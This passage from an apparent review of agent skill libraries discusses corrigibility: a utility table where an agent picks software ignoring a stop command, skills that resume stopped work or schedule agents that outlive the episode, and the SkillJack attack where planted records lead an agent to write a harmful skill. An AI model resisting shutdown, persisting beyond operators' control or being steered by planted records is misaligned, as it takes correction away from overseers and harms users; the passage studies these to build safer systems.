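| | Software that obeys the stop command | Software that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
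| f | 99 | 1,100 |
| U_S + f if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the stop command, because doing so gains it one point in normal work and f cancels the entire loss of 1,000. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the loss. A variant by coauthor Stuart Armstrong avoids this failure but leads the agent to act as if it held false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that meets all their conditions. They also could not say how many resources an agent should devote to keeping its creations stoppable, since an agent told to do so "at all costs" might waste them on endless checks.

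Language models don't maximise a formula like this, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. The problem it describes could still arise in training. SAGE, CODESKILL and SkillRise don't reward skill writers for skills that stop cleanly or are easy to remove. Training a writer to save steps doesn't encourage it to add a stop check, which takes an extra step.

### Does a skill count as a created system?

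The machinery software is hardly an agent, but it matters because it keeps machines moving after the agent that wrote it has stopped. Whether a skill in the library matters for the same reason depends on the kind of skill.

A passive function such as the merging script runs only when something calls it, so nothing continues once the operator stops both the caller and the script. The operator must still decide what to do about half-finished work, such as a file that the script was overwriting. Soares and colleagues raise the same question about the building site. Halting every machine at once could endanger people nearby, and taking down the unfinished building would require part of the agent to stay active for hours or days.

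Written instructions don't act either, but they influence what a later model chooses to do. Suppose the sales skill contained the step "if the last run stopped early, finish its work first". If an operator stopped a run because it was doing something wrong, the next run would resume that work, even though neither run was trying to resist the operator. The created system in this case is the next episode together with the text it loads, so the corrigibility condition should cover both.

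The condition applies most clearly to a skill that starts further agents. A version of the sales skill might schedule a new agent every night to check the branches' totals. The schedule is stored outside the library, so neither ending the episode that set it up nor deleting the skill cancels it. To meet the condition, the harness would have to record every agent that a skill starts and send the operator's stop command to all of them. Developers have to build this in deliberately, just as Salesforce's research agent needed a guard added to its harness before its workers kept to their task. No experiment described so far stops an agent and then checks whether the agents its skills started have stopped too.

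### Going back to an earlier version

A version history lets people see what changed in a skill and restore an earlier version. Public skills on GitHub have one automatically because every commit records an edit.

The best evidence that old versions are worth keeping comes from *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026). In this study, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol rewrote skills for 30 rounds without seeing any test results. The rewritten skills drifted towards what each model would have written from scratch, and they did worse on SkillsBench than the originals. Restoring lost content, which was possible only because the old versions still existed, improved the skills. It helped most when the model would not have written the restored items itself. Cutting items from the original skills also lowered scores more when the model would not have thought of those items. The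 difference was 8.0 points for Luna and 2.3 points for Sol.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version after a change goes wrong. PSN's rule, which triggers a rollback after a drop of more than 20% over three recent tasks, can act too quickly. If each task counts as a pass or a fail, one extra failure is enough, even if it was bad luck. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a change to an agent's harness becomes permanent only after the system has checked a way to undo it. If a change alters a time limit of 30 seconds, the system stores the old value. If there was no time limit before, undoing the change means deleting the new setting.

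An older version may also be unsafe. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) held the current version, the proposed updates and the test results fixed, and varied only what the system did after rejecting an update. Keeping the current version could preserve a failure that the tests had already detected. In the paper's example, a service starts to let users withdraw permissions. A program written before this change can keep acting on a withdrawn permission, and its good past scores may still favour it over a correct repair. A rollback rule therefore needs the option of switching a skill off.

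Rollback doesn't undo effects outside the system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the recovery procedure in advance, identifying irreversible actions, and placing stricter controls on them before the update takes effect.

### Pruning, expiry and approval

*Pruning* removes skills that seem useless or harmful, and *expiry* removes those unused for some time. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested expiry on its own. The agent in the study attempts one task, such as a machine-learning competition, 50 or 100 times and saves what it learns as skills. The harness deletes any skill the agent has not selected for five attempts in a row.

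| What happens to the library | Average change in results |
|---|---|
| The harness deletes unused skills | +4.1% |
| The harness turns proven skills into permanent rules | +3.0% |
| The harness merges similar skills | +2.2% |

Tam and colleagues found that deleting skills improved results in all six settings (three models on two benchmarks), by 1.0% to 6.8% relative to a library that keeps everything. In one setting, 31 skills were left at the end, compared with 312 without deletion. A library without deletion had improved results by only 2.1% over having no skills. But deletion left the agent's record of past attempts untouched, so a lesson could remain there after its skill was deleted. Tam and colleagues measured performance, not whether the agent stopped following deleted lessons.

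Other experiments switch off several kinds of maintenance at once. In AutoRefine, a system reviewed by Li, the pass rate on travel planning fell from 35.6% to 31.1% without regular pruning and merging. The library grew to 4.5 times its size, and the share of skills in use dropped from 71% to 8%. *SkillOps* (2026) reports 79.5% success with its maintenance process and 71.9% without it. Retiring skills accounted for little of that difference, while repairing them and adding checks mattered more. The most direct way to judge a single skill, described in *SkillBrew* (2026), is to rerun the same episodes without it and compare the results. A model then decides whether to keep, rewrite or permanently remove the skill.

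Tam and colleagues' rule suits an agent that repeats one task, where five attempts without using a skill are good evidence against it, but it would suit the sales office badly. Even OpenClaw's 30-day limit is too short for a monthly report. Because 1 July and 1 August are 31 days apart, OpenClaw would archive `merge-branch-sales` just before the office needed it. That mistake is easy to reverse because an archived skill still exists, whereas SkillBrew's removals are final.

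Approval comes before any of this and keeps bad skills out of the library. The evidence for automatic checks is fairly strong. Li cites CoEvoSkills, whose pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 71.1% to 41.1% without its automatic checker. There is much less evidence for human approval, and no experiment described so far measures how many bad skills people catch when an agent asks them to approve new ones.

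### Skills that depend on other skills

Deleting a skill can break others that call it. Voyager's `mineCobblestone` calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if the character has no pickaxe. Without `craftWoodenPickaxe`, `mineCobblestone` stops with an error when the character has no pickaxe but still works when the character has one, so a quick test could easily miss the error.

*SkillDAG* (2026) defines skill A as dependent on skill B if removing B measurably lowers A's success rate. The paper presents this removal test as the ideal way to confirm a dependence. If B in turn depends on skill C, deleting C can also break A.

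SAGE bans functions that call other stored functions, so deleting one can't break another. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a library that repairs or discards every skill that relied on a deleted part. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) stores the links between skills, including which must come before which, separately from the skills themselves, and can reverse an edit that fails a targeted test.

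No one seems to have deleted a shared skill and then measured all the skills built on it. Tam and colleagues deleted only skills that the agent had stopped using, and SkillBrew's reruns measure the agent's task performance, not the effect on other skills. It is therefore unclear how much damage pruning does in a library with many layers, such as PSN's.

Dependencies in public skills are common and mostly undeclared. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million skills in *Skills Are Not Islands* and found that 8.9% (about 128,000) rely on other skills. They also found that 58.7% of the skills share their name with at least one other, so a name alone doesn't identify which one to delete.

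### Deleted skills that come back

A skill can also return after somebody deletes it. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVION*, built 88 test cases in which an operator had removed a skill from the official list, but related material remained in places such as transcripts, memory entries or archived files. Without further safeguards, the skill came back in all 88. When the researchers deleted the material from all these places together and added a check to stop leftovers from becoming a working skill again, the skill came back in 10 cases, and all the ordinary tasks still succeeded. Every case contained enough material to rebuild the skill, so the experiment shows that removing a skill from the list can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

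Deleting the source material but keeping the skill fails too. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called SkillJack, in which planted records of past work lead an agent to write a harmful skill. After the researchers deleted the records, 80% of the attacks still worked. To remove a procedure reliably, an operator therefore has to find the skill, its sources and anything later derived from it. The survey covers 683 papers and finds little evidence on how to find the derived material.

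Some libraries keep a list of what they have removed. *SELM* (2026) describes a "graveyard" of skills that retrieval ignores and that cannot return under the same identity. A near-copy under a new name might get past this rule, though it would still have to improve results on a set of test tasks. The system in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects new skills that closely resemble ones it removed as harmful, but lets skills return if it retired them only because the model no longer needed them.

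### Readable files and copied files

A single operator can correct a library much more easily than a model's weights. A person can read the sales skill, find the step about commas, change it and compare the results before and after. Resetting a library also loses little if the model can write its skills again, as SAGE's agent could.

Reviewing a skill takes more work than opening one file, however. Jia and colleagues found that 60% to 78% of the security-relevant skills that others depended on were reachable only through another skill, so a reviewer who read just the top one would miss them. Libraries can also be large, and few people would read all 312 skills that one agent collected on a single task.

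A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it for every user at once, but an open-weight model or a skill folder can't be recalled once it has spread. According to Li, 93.6% of the 157 malicious skills confirmed in one study disappeared from the public registries after researchers reported them. But taking a skill off a registry doesn't delete it from the machines of people who installed it, and Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill in a separate code repository. Users of Claude Code have complained that skills spread as snapshots that lose their original source and version number. If the sister company's copy of `merge-branch-sales` later causes trouble, its staff may not know that the sales office has already corrected the original.
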